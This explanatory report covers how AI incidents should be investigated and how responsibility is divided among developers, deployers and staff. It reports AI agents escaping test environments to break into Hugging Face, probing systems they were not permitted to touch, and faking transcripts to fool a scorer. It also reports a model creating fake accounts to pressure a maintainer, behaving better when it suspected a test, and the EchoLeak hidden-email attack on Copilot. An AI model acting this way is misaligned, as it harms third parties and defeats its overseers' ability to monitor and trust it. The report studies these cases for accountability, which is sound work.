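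OpenAI removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model, to protect its intellectual property. Wijk and colleagues marked the omission and stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented. METR and Redwood were independent enough to reach their own conclusions about the agents but, unlike the NTSB, had no power to extend the inquiry to managers.

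Hugging Face also published an analysis in late July. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), it was more technical than OpenAI's and included evidence from the company's systems. A victim can document what attackers did to it but can't see what happened in meetings at the company that developed the attacking agents. Forlini also noted that OpenAI's report left out the exact instructions it had given the agents, though METR and Redwood gave at least a general description. The instructions told agents to use only a particular intended weakness and warned that other approaches would fail.

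### Did anyone examine deadlines or commercial pressure?

Neither of the August reports examined whether a deadline, a budget or competition had affected the decisions to continue and restart the tests. METR and Redwood's questions didn't cover this. OpenAI called its report an account of technical lessons and gave no reason for restarting on 7 July, so readers can't tell whether managers were in a hurry.

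OpenAI tests models before release to find out what safeguards they need. At the end of August it was preparing to launch another model, Astra, from the same family as one of the models involved in an attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. An investigator should ask which decisions depended on the test results in early July, who had set the dates, and whether anyone had argued for a longer pause.

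There could be an innocent explanation. Stopping the tests also delayed finding out how dangerous the models were, which might have seemed the greater risk. This argument is stronger if OpenAI was going to release a model on a fixed date with or without the results. But then the investigator should also ask why it couldn't postpone the release.

Later events are weaker evidence. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) described a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, as part of streamlining before a public share offering. OpenAI disputed this and said the team still existed. Even if the report was right, a reorganisation at the end of July can't have contributed to a break-in two weeks earlier. It might help show the company's priorities, but only alongside documents from before the restart.

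Nguyen and colleagues looked directly at management's decisions, but they reconstructed those decisions mostly from OpenAI's disclosures, so they couldn't establish what the decision-makers had been thinking. They list inquiries by the Federal Trade Commission, a US Senate subcommittee and the attorneys general of several states, including California and Florida. Those bodies could ask about deadlines and money.

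### "Rogue agents" and the people in charge

News reports often called OpenAI's agents "rogue", but several experts found the reality more complicated. One of them, Alan Woodward, said in Scientific American, "Was this really running amok? No." OpenAI described "dangerous actions that no human directed", which is true in that nobody ordered the attack, but people had chosen the agents' goals, tools and surroundings.

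Nguyen and colleagues think such language can damage an investigation. They argue that an AI model's outputs result from human processes and decisions, and that OpenAI's managers set both the agents' goals and the limits on their behaviour. Their longer report, hosted by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, treats the incident as a case of "AI model hazards", meaning ordinary failures of technical and operational safeguards for which a company can be held accountable. Investigators who begin by asking why the model misbehaved may help the company present the event as too strange for anyone to have foreseen. Nguyen and colleagues count 64 days from the first observation on 26 May to the shutdown of the last version on 29 July.

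In a report on OpenAI's compliance with its restructuring agreements, Not For Private Gain (2026) similarly emphasises OpenAI employees' decisions about supervising the models, responding to their coordination and resuming the tests. It argues that OpenAI's nonprofit must ultimately answer for these decisions because the company had made commitments to state attorneys general about safety decisions of this kind.

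METR's priority, by contrast, is for investigators to find out what "motives" drove an agent's misconduct and how training produced them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It wants them to ask whether particular training runs rewarded similar behaviour, whether the behaviour appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fix would remove the cause. METR had already documented 44 incidents at four large developers in which agents acted against their users' intentions. One company's decision to restart a test can't explain all of those. If the way companies train models makes this behaviour likely, better night-shift rules at OpenAI won't prevent it at other developers.

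An investigator who looked only at training might recommend different rewards but never ask about the restart, so staff would respond to the next unexpected behaviour with the same confusion. If the investigator looked only at managers, on-call staff might get clear authority to stop a run, but the models would still constantly look for ways to cheat, and staff would have to stop runs every night.

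The approaches are compatible because people also make decisions about training. OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent and to work with other agents. After the break-in, it reviewed old training records and found that one run had increasingly produced agents that probed systems they were not supposed to touch, and had sometimes rewarded them for it. This is the kind of technical cause METR wants investigators to find. It also raises a question for managers, because evidence of the problem was accumulating in OpenAI's records while its monitors were concentrated elsewhere.

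METR and Redwood couldn't pursue this because the terms of their investigation excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of what may be the most important technical cause and of the decisions that matter most to Nguyen and colleagues.

OpenAI called the incident the result of a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", but Nguyen and colleagues dispute that it was unforeseeable. How much anyone could have foreseen probably depends on the date. In late May, a team had seen one agent using the message board and some unauthorised internet access, and few people would have predicted an attack on another company from that. By 7 July, OpenAI had found an administrator-level compromise of one of its own systems. Someone who knew all the earlier observations could then have foreseen another escape, even without guessing the target. But the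 leaders didn't know them all, so what they could have foreseen also depended on how information moved inside the company.

Investigators can write "the agents broke into Hugging Face" without excusing anyone if they distinguish causing harm from deserving blame, as Porter and colleagues do. The word "rogue" blurs this distinction because it usually describes someone who could have chosen to behave.

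### The dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact for it.

OpenAI and the dismissed employees gave different reasons for the firings. Korbak said OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. According to Balesni, OpenAI said he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied (NPR, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). Wang said the company's reason was that she had opened an executive's email.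 She said OpenAI had given her access for recruiting work and never completed her request to remove it.

OpenAI said that all three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company denied the dismissals had anything to do with "safety concerns or speaking out". A research leader told staff in a memo that OpenAI agreed with the researchers' recommendations and did not dismiss people for raising concerns. OpenAI published no details of the violations, and METR declined to comment.

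The available evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI may have had good reasons that it couldn't publish without exposing private information, and the former employees have an interest in defending their conduct. Nguyen and colleagues treat a disputed explanation as more settled than it is when they call it "telling" that OpenAI fired people who had raised alarms about its internal processes.

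The dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking even if OpenAI was right. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak and no longer knew which conduct was acceptable. The three also feared that the company would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors less access. OpenAI replied that it remained committed to outside evaluation. The claim that employees had become afraid to speak rests on the three former employees' word, and no survey or count of internal reports has tested it.

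It matters here because OpenAI's review of its own response was still unfinished in August. To complete it, OpenAI would need the team from May and the on-call staff from June to describe honestly what they saw and whom they told. An employee who believes Korbak lost his job for talking to investigators may say as little as possible. OpenAI could have reduced this risk by writing down, before the inquiry began, what staff could share with METR and who would decide whether someone had broken the rules. Neither side's account mentions safeguards at OpenAI like those European airline staff have.

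### Incidents involving a contractor and a government tester

At OpenAI one company controlled the models, the test and the staff. Two other incidents in 2026 involved more than one organisation.

In July, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had reached real systems from a test environment that a contractor had misconfigured. In a later assessment of its models' cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic looked for what in training had caused the "biased reasoning" shown by one model, Claude Mythos 5, but couldn't identify a single root cause. It found that such reasoning had become less common in later models, which it tentatively attributed to changes in training. It also acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misconduct this severe.

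That assessment is close to what METR asks for, although the company assessed its own models. It searched its training for a cause and didn't find one, so nobody should assume the behaviour has gone for good. Because the test environment was misconfigured, a full review would also establish who wrote the configuration, whether Anthropic or the contractor was supposed to check it, and how long it took anyone to notice that Claude was touching real systems. If the contractor's engineer made a mistake under a tight deadline that Anthropic had set, both organisations' decisions contributed.

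The second incident happened during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. In July, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says that no harm resulted. Anthropic was the developer, and the institute was both deployer and operator because it set up and ran the test. Each published an analysis in October.

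In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the institute replayed the scenario with changes. Telling the model that its target was a real person with no part in the test didn't make it attack less often, although when asked separately it often said such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often but were more likely to say they were being tested, so their better behaviour may not carry over to situations they believe are real.

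Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". During the test, the model had internet access and its safeguards against hacking were turned off. The institute's experiment makes those settings more important, because if a plain warning about a real person didn't restrain the model, the testers couldn't have relied on better instructions and needed to protect people mainly by limiting what the model could reach. A reviewer would want to know who approved internet access, what they thought the model might do with it, and whether Anthropic had told them anything that should have changed their minds.

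The titles of both October analyses refer to alignment, meaning whether a model does what people intend. Neither Anthropic nor the institute was a neutral judge of that, because Anthropic would look bad if the model was badly trained, and the institute would look bad if the test was badly set up. Readers can at least compare the two analyses, and each organisation had a reason to point out anything the other had missed. At OpenAI, only outsiders had that reason, and they could ask only the questions OpenAI had agreed to.

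## How can responsibility be divided when several organisations had a part?

When one company builds an AI system, another buys it and a nurse or driver supervises it, each can often say truthfully that nothing would have gone wrong without the others. An investigator can get past this by asking the same four questions about every party:

- What did it control?
- What did it know, or what could it have learned with reasonable effort?
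- What duty did it have, under the law, a contract or its own rules?
- What could it have changed, and at what cost?

The first three largely overlap with Porter and colleagues' conditions for blame. The fourth matters most for recommendations, because the party best placed to fix a problem may not be the one most at fault. In the sepsis case, an engineer at the software company might need only a week to make the software show how old the readings are. That recommendation should therefore go to the company, even if a court decides that the warning in the manual met the company's legal duty.

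The drawbacks of a change include any new danger it creates, such as the needless hard braking that worried Uber's engineers. Investigators who ignore these drawbacks will recommend every safeguard they can think of.

### Why courts use percentages

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). McGee wasn't a defendant, because he had already settled with the victims.

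The jury put the victims' losses at about $129 million. Tesla's third came to $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to set the verdict aside. Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that in July Florida's attorney general asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the losses. That limit would cut the punitive damages to about $128 million.

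A court needs percentages because it has to divide a sum of money, but they are much less useful for preventing the next crash. If the jury was right that a better design would have prevented this crash, then either party could have prevented it alone, McGee by watching the road or Tesla by changing the car. A safety report can list both as contributing factors without giving either a share.

One party's share also depends on how badly the others behaved. If McGee had also been drunk, the jury might have reduced Tesla's share to 20%, although the car would have needed the same changes. Compensation can also depend on who was hurt. Marquette Law School notes that in most states, a driver with McGee's share of the fault would have collected nothing if he had sued Tesla over his own injuries.

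The appeal is partly about what Tesla could have changed in 2019 and what the drawbacks would have been. The victims' lawyers named three missing features: a block on using Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed with three other business groups, replies that these weren't standard in 2019, that the extra braking would have caused false alarms, and that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features. It also argues that large verdicts will discourage companies from adding new safety technology.

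The point about false alarms is good, but it applies only to the braking, since a block on certain roads wouldn't have made any car stop suddenly. What other manufacturers did in 2019 may matter a great deal in deciding whether Tesla should pay, but very little in deciding whether it should add the features now.

### Finding out why an AI agent acted as it did

Investigators need to know why the system behaved as it did before they can decide what each organisation should change. The cause is particularly hard to establish with AI agents, which carry out tasks using tools such as web browsers and email accounts. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of agent incidents into three groups and matches each group to the records investigators would need.

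| Causes | What they include | Records that help |
|---|---|---|
| System | Training data and methods, the developer's standing instructions, and the software connecting the model to its tools | Technical documentation, records of each update, logs from every component |
| Contextual | The user's request, the available tools, and the information the agent came across | Prompts, pages and emails the agent read, tool permissions, versions and errors |
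| Cognitive | Failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out the choice | The model's written reasoning, answers and actions |

Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to describe behaviour and stress that it doesn't imply a human-like mind. They also warn that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer.

Their case study is EchoLeak, a weakness that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions, and Copilot would reveal confidential information without the user doing anything. The contextual cause was the malicious email. The system cause was software that failed to filter either the instructions coming in or the confidential information going out. The cognitive cause remains unknown. Copilot may have mistaken the instructions for a genuine request, or recognised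 them as malicious and followed them anyway. Microsoft might need a different fix in each case, and outsiders can't tell which happened without Copilot's logs and reasoning.

The groups also help show who can act. The developer can filter what reaches the model, while the company using the agent can limit which mailboxes and websites it opens. But the framework has no obvious place for a deadline or a staffing decision. Ezell and colleagues took inspiration from an aviation scheme whose top level is organisational influence, but their own categories cover design choices and not the reasons for them. An investigator could use their framework to analyse the agent and a method such as AcciMap or CAST to analyse the company.

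### Working out who was supposed to do what

Even with good logs, investigators may find that several people each thought a task was someone else's. *What's my role?*, by researchers at the University of York, describes a way to map who is responsible for what. Every entry takes the form "actor A is responsible for occurrence O", where the actor can be a person, an organisation or an AI system, and the occurrence is a decision, an action or an omission. Analysts draw the actors and their tasks, then add what passes between them, such as a dataset or a warning.

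They then use a list of prompts to check the map for tasks that are missing, have no owner or are assigned to the wrong person. The prompts also cover whether one person has too many tasks, whether two people have the same task, and whether the result is late, incomplete or wrong. The researchers developed these prompts from earlier work on responsibility in high-risk systems.

One of their examples is a tool they were developing to predict whether a patient with type 2 diabetes has a high or low risk of complications within six months. The clinician can disagree with its prediction. But if the public data used for training contain too few patients from some groups, and the developer doesn't correct for this, the predictions for those patients may be misleading. The clinician then bears a risk that someone else created, and may have no way to detect it. The researchers call a person in this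 position a "liability sink", a concept close to Elish's moral crumple zone.

A hospital can draw such a map before it buys anything, when it is still easy to assign an owner to any task that lacks one. The method has had less testing as a way of judging conduct after an accident. When the York team applied it to the Tempe crash, they already had the official findings, and they acknowledged that deciding who is morally accountable may be highly subjective.

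### When is a human check a real safeguard?

Many such maps include a person who is supposed to catch the machine's mistakes. Experiments suggest that people are often bad at this. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to help when the person was better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better.

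*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested how 27 radiologists classified breast scans when given suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The radiologists were reading old scans for a study, and they might have been more or less careful with a patient waiting for the result.

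Training doesn't seem to stop people from relying too much on AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a small trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI and knew they could ignore the chatbot's advice. Those who saw error-free advice scored about 85% on diagnostic reasoning, while those who saw advice with deliberate errors in half the cases scored about 73%.

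In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies ask. He warned that requiring a human check can make a faulty system look acceptable. The requirement also lets the developer and the agency blame the person who does the checking.

Human checks can still be useful. A nurse who looks at a patient learns things that aren't in the electronic record, and Vaccaro and colleagues' results are most encouraging for situations like this. But a check is nominal if the person has no time to do it, has only the information the machine had, or would get into trouble for stopping the work. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* makes a similar point about paperwork: "An organizational chart is not an oversight control." It advises companies to record who reviews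 the system, what that person may decide, and what should prompt them to step in.

The best evidence that a human reviewer is a real safeguard is the number of mistakes they catch. A hospital could slip 20 old cases, all of patients who later became seriously ill, into an ordinary night's alerts and count how many the nurse acts on before being told that they are tests. If the nurse acts on 17, the review is a safeguard, but if the nurse acts on only four, it is a formality. The approval rate alone is weak evidence, because a reviewer who approves 99% of a system's decisions may be supervising an excellent system or may not be checking the decisions at all.

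### A hospital with more alerts than time

An invented case shows how the four questions work together. Every night, a hospital uses a model to screen 1,000 patients for signs that they are about to deteriorate. One night, 20 of them are. The model flags 16 of the 20, along with 98 patients who will be fine, for a total of 114 alerts. Each alert takes three minutes to read, so reading them all would take 5.7 hours. The hospital has given one nurse two hours for the job, which is enough time to read 40 alerts.

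The alerts appear in order of bed number, which is unrelated to risk. On average, the 40 the nurse reads will include 5.6 of the 16 true alerts (40 × 16/114), and about 10 true alerts will go unread. On this night, one of the patients whose alert nobody reads has a cardiac arrest and dies.

The developer set the threshold, the score above which the model raises an alert, aiming to catch the 80% of deteriorating patients promised in its advertising. Its manual told customers to expect about 11 alerts per 100 patients. The hospital had planned a four-week pilot, with extra staff in the first week and normal staffing after that. But it would lose a $60,000 discount if it missed the start date in the contract, so its chief operating officer cut the pilot to two days. Extra staff were helping on both days, and nobody saw a backlog. A week before the death, the nurse told a manager that most alerts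 were going unread.

| | Developer | Hospital managers | Nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | The threshold and the order of the list | Reading time, the pilot and the start date | How carefully to read 40 alerts |
| Knew or could have learned | The number of alerts; could have asked about staffing | The number of alerts, and later the backlog | That alerts were going unread, but not which ones mattered |
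| Duty | Supply a tool that hospitals can use safely | Staff the check and test it under normal conditions | Read what time allows and report problems |
| Could have changed | Sort the list by risk, for a few days' work | Add 3.7 hours of nursing a night, for $185 at $50 an hour | Very little beyond reporting the backlog |

The findings and recommendations might read like this:

- **Developer:** It listed alerts by bed number and set the threshold without asking how many alerts the hospital could read. The patient who died had the 12th-highest score, so a list sorted by risk would have put that alert among the first 40. The developer should sort the list for all its customers and ask each one about its staffing before setting the threshold.
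- **Hospital:** The chief operating officer dropped the part of the pilot that would have revealed the backlog, in order to keep a discount. Managers then left the staffing unchanged after the nurse's warning. The hospital should pay for enough reading time, and should repeat the pilot with normal staffing before using the model on any more wards.
- **Nurse:** The nurse read as many alerts as two hours allowed and had reported the backlog. There is no recommendation for the nurse.

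If this patient's score had ranked 90th out of 114, sorting the list wouldn't have saved them, so the order of the list would not be a contributing factor in the death. The investigator could still recommend sorting it to help other patients. If the 40 highest scores included 10 of the 16 true alerts, the nurse would read 10 true alerts in the same two hours instead of 5.6. Raising the threshold to show only those 40 alerts would help the nurse just as much, but it would hide the other six true alerts from anyone who had time to look.

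Extra staff would do more. For $185 a night, somebody would read all 16 true alerts, at a cost of about $18 for each of the 10 that the nurse would otherwise miss. This would cost about $67,500 a year, slightly more than the discount the hospital had protected. The report should also establish who proposed the start date. If the developer's sales team offered the discount to get a contract signed before the end of a quarter, the developer also helped to shorten the pilot.

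In a different version of the case, the nurse opens the patient's alert at one in the morning, sees that the patient's blood pressure is falling, and records a bedside visit that never takes place. The nurse knew of the danger, could have gone to the bed or called a doctor, and lied in the record. Few colleagues would say they would have done the same, so the nurse fails the substitution test, and discipline would be fair.

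The backlog no longer explains the death, because the nurse did read this alert. It might still have contributed if two hours left no time for visits and other nurses were also recording visits they hadn't made, so the investigator should compare their records with the ward's door logs or cameras. If only this nurse did it, staffing is probably not a contributing factor. But about 10 true alerts a night still go unread, so the report should keep the recommendations to the developer and the hospital, as responses to dangers the investigation happened to uncover.

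### What EU law requires of developers and deployers

The EU AI Act divides duties over high-risk systems in a similar way. Developers must manage risks, build in automatic logging, tell customers how accurate the system is, and design it so people can oversee it effectively. Deployers must follow the instructions, monitor the system, keep logs for at least six months, and report risks and incidents, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*.

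Deployers must also assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. Allowing two hours for 5.7 hours of work hardly looks like necessary support. But Article 26 also preserves deployers' freedom to organise their own resources, so a hospital could argue that the law leaves staffing to its managers.

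No court has settled how to divide responsibility under the EU's AI Act, because the relevant duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* puts AI in medical devices in the second group. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

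The rules for medical AI could change again, because a Commission proposal would move medical devices to another part of the Act's product list (CPME, 2026). The July regulation has already done this for machinery, so the requirements for AI in machinery will come through machinery law instead. Until either set of rules applies, an investigator can use the Act's duties as a benchmark for good practice but can't report that anybody broke them. The hospital and the developer still have duties under existing medical, employment and negligence law.

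A deployer takes on a developer's duties when it becomes one, for instance by substantially modifying a high-risk system or putting its own name on it. The original developer must then cooperate with the new one and give it the information it needs. The July regulation added fines for failing to do so, and for breaking the rules on agreements between developers and their suppliers.

### Who pays, and what contracts can change

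Laws other than the AI Act govern compensation. The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, including AI and other software, that go on sale in the EU after 9 December 2026. The injured person has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

Proving a defect in an AI system is difficult without seeing inside it, so the directive has rules on disclosure. If the claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective, though the manufacturer can try to prove otherwise. A court can also presume a defect or a causal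 link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

Under the directive, unlike in the Florida verdict, a manufacturer's liability to the injured person doesn't shrink because a third party also contributed to the harm. In a case like Benavides, the victims could therefore claim all their losses from the manufacturer, which could then try to recover some of the money from the driver under national law. The directive doesn't provide for punitive damages, which made up most of the Florida award.

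A hospital that only uses a model isn't its manufacturer, so the family in the invented case could use the directive against the developer over the unsorted list, but would need national negligence law to claim against the hospital over its staffing. The disclosure rules wouldn't make the hospital hand over its rotas, though national law might. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims involving AI easier, but abandoned it in 2025.

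The directive stops manufacturers from using a contract to escape liability to an injured person, but they can still use one to pass the cost to a customer. Suppose the hospital's contract requires clinicians to verify every alert, even though the nurse can read only 40 of the 114 alerts each night. The contract also limits the developer's liability to one year's fees of $150,000 and requires the hospital to cover any claim above that. If the family wins $2 million from the developer, the hospital pays $1.85 million, provided the terms are valid under national law.

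A clause like this shows who agreed to pay, and it may show that the developer expected mistakes, but it doesn't show who could have prevented the death with the least effort or expense. Tesla likewise argued that McGee was fully to blame because the law and the owner's manual made the driver responsible even when Autopilot was on, but the jury found that Tesla had contributed.

### The duty is in one place and the logs are in another

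The organisation that has to explain an AI decision often doesn't have the evidence to do so. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (Piernot and Jankov) describes how companies often log what goes into and out of an AI service but not the model version, settings or thresholds behind a particular result. Suppliers also update models, so a system that a company tested in spring may behave differently by autumn.

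The AI Act will only partly close this gap, because deployers must keep logs only "to the extent those logs are under their control", as IAPP puts it. In the hospital case, the hospital would know which alerts the nurse opened and how many staff were on duty. If the model runs on the developer's servers, only the developer may know the patient's exact score, the threshold and the version in use that night. Neither organisation could then show on its own both that the patient ranked 12th and that the nurse had only two hours.

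Logs can also be deleted before anyone asks for them, or never stored at all. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic normally kept prompts and answers for 30 days, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI let some approved customers opt out of storage. They acknowledged that these practices protect privacy but may make a full investigation impossible. They suggested keeping records longer when an agent handles riskier work, such as financial decisions or purchases.

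The Benavides case shows what can happen when one party controls the evidence. Thadani and Siddiqui describe in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* how the car uploaded a record of what its cameras had captured to Tesla's servers within moments of the crash, then marked its own copy for deletion. About two months later, a police officer took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data were corrupted. Tesla told the victims' lawyers that it didn't have the record. In October 2024, a hacker working for the lawyers found the car's copy within minutes, and Tesla later admitted that the data had been on its servers all along.

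Tesla's lawyer said the company had been "clumsy" but had hidden nothing. Judge Bloom at first found too little evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but ordered it to pay for recovering them. Electrek reports that in October 2025 she sanctioned the company for "willful" and "deliberate" violations.

Both sides said the record supported their case. It showed that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian about 116 feet ahead, or roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds away at 62 mph. Tesla argued that an attentive driver would have had time to react, and the victims' lawyers argued that the car had failed to warn the driver. Both statements could be true, and an investigator would want to report both.

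A deployer has the most power to negotiate access to logs before it signs the contract. The hospital could have required the developer to store the score, threshold and model version for every alert for two years, and to hand them over within a week of a serious incident. At 114 alerts a night, that would be about 83,000 short records, which would cost almost nothing to keep.

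## Who should investigate AI incidents, and would protecting evidence shield companies?

A hospital can negotiate access to a developer's logs, but it is unlikely to get the developer's emails about a launch date, and the developer has no right to the hospital's staffing records. An investigator who needs both the emails and the staffing records must have authority over both organisations or be invited by each. Four kinds of investigator could do this work.

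| | Independence | Access | Expertise | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own review | Low, because managers set its limits | Potentially everything the company holds | Knows the system best | Can order its own staff to answer, but nobody else |
| An outside body it invites | Reaches its own conclusions, on terms the company accepts | Whatever the company agrees to | Often strong on models, weaker on management | None |
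| An existing sector board | High | Broad, within its sector | Strong on accidents, but may need to hire AI specialists | Usually some, such as the NTSB's subpoena |
| A new national AI board | Depends on the law that creates it | Depends on the same law | Would have to recruit, partly from the companies it investigates | Only if the law grants it |

An existing safety board is well placed to investigate an AI failure in its own field. The NTSB investigated the Tempe crash without needing a new law, and HSSIB could investigate a sepsis tool used across English hospitals. No equivalent body covers a company testing hacking agents on its own servers. After the Hugging Face break-in, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI argued that no US agency had both the mandate and the expertise to establish what happened. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* describes their proposal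 for a federal body, modelled on the NTSB, that could compel documents and testimony and bring in outside experts such as METR. To limit the burden on developers, the body would open an investigation only when clear triggers were met and would examine only the incident itself, and the law would protect some confidential information.

### What METR asked for and what it got

METR published its own proposal on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, according to METR's *Updates*. It wants companies to log incidents in which agents defy their users or developers, and to have independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones. A full investigation might take months, so a narrower one could establish the basic facts first. The table compares the access METR wanted, as summarised by The Decoder, with the access OpenAI gave METR and Redwood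 in August.

| METR's proposal | The August investigation |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Could not run the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from one week |
| Interviews with staff | Access to nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed scope |
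| Ideally, experiments that remove parts of the training data to see what changes | Outside the agreed scope |

OpenAI supplied about $400,000 in computing credits for the work. But it let the investigators publish only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, though their private report to the company contained more than a hundred.

Wijk and colleagues, who investigated by invitation, wrote in a footnote that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, and that knowing this affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stood by their conclusions. An NTSB investigator doesn't have this worry, because Boeing can't refuse to have the next crash investigated. METR's earlier study of four developers depended at least as much on the companies' cooperation. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026),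 any company could have withdrawn partway through for any reason, although none had the right to approve the final text.

Even if better terms got them everything on The Decoder's list, investigators might not learn why OpenAI restarted its tests. The list includes staff interviews but no launch schedules, budgets or minutes of management meetings.

Companies can also reasonably worry about giving outsiders access, because any organisation that holds several developers' secrets, including a national board, would be an obvious target for attackers. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

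### A duty to report is not a power to investigate

Most legislation passed so far covers what companies must report. The deadlines below for Europe and California come from Sidhu and colleagues, and New York's comes from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A "serious incident" involving a high-risk system | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, otherwise 15 | Not covered |
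| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | A few, mainly a model deceiving its developer |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same definition as California's | 72 hours | The same few |

Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), called it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028 and check how a company works in general, so they might catch an understaffed night shift before anything goes wrong, but they aren't meant to reconstruct a particular incident.

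The Hugging Face break-in may not have met California's definition. Nobody died or was hurt, so the clause most likely to apply is the one on a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, which excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had learned to make their transcripts show a different command from the one they had run. About 7% of the transcripts evaluated contained some of this, always on a small scale. But the deception was mostly aimed at an automated scorer, and a lawyer could argue that this was cheating on a test, not an attempt to escape the developer's control. If it is unclear whether California's law covers even the best-known AI incident of the year, the law will not capture most near misses.

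A report also gives the authorities little information. In California, it must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the company was using the model internally. The company sends it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general can sue a company that fails to do so for up to $1 million per violation. The duty to report does not entitle officials to interview the on-call engineer or read emails about the launch date.

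European authorities will be able to go further. Under the AI Act they can demand a high-risk system's documentation and training data and, in limited circumstances, its source code. Article 73 also requires the provider to investigate incidents and to tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. This is the closest AI equivalent to the rule against moving wreckage after a crash. However, these duties cover only high-risk systems, so after the July postponement they will probably have little effect before December 2027. Authorities could obtain a staffing rota or a sales contract only if they could show that it was relevant to whether the company had obeyed the Act.

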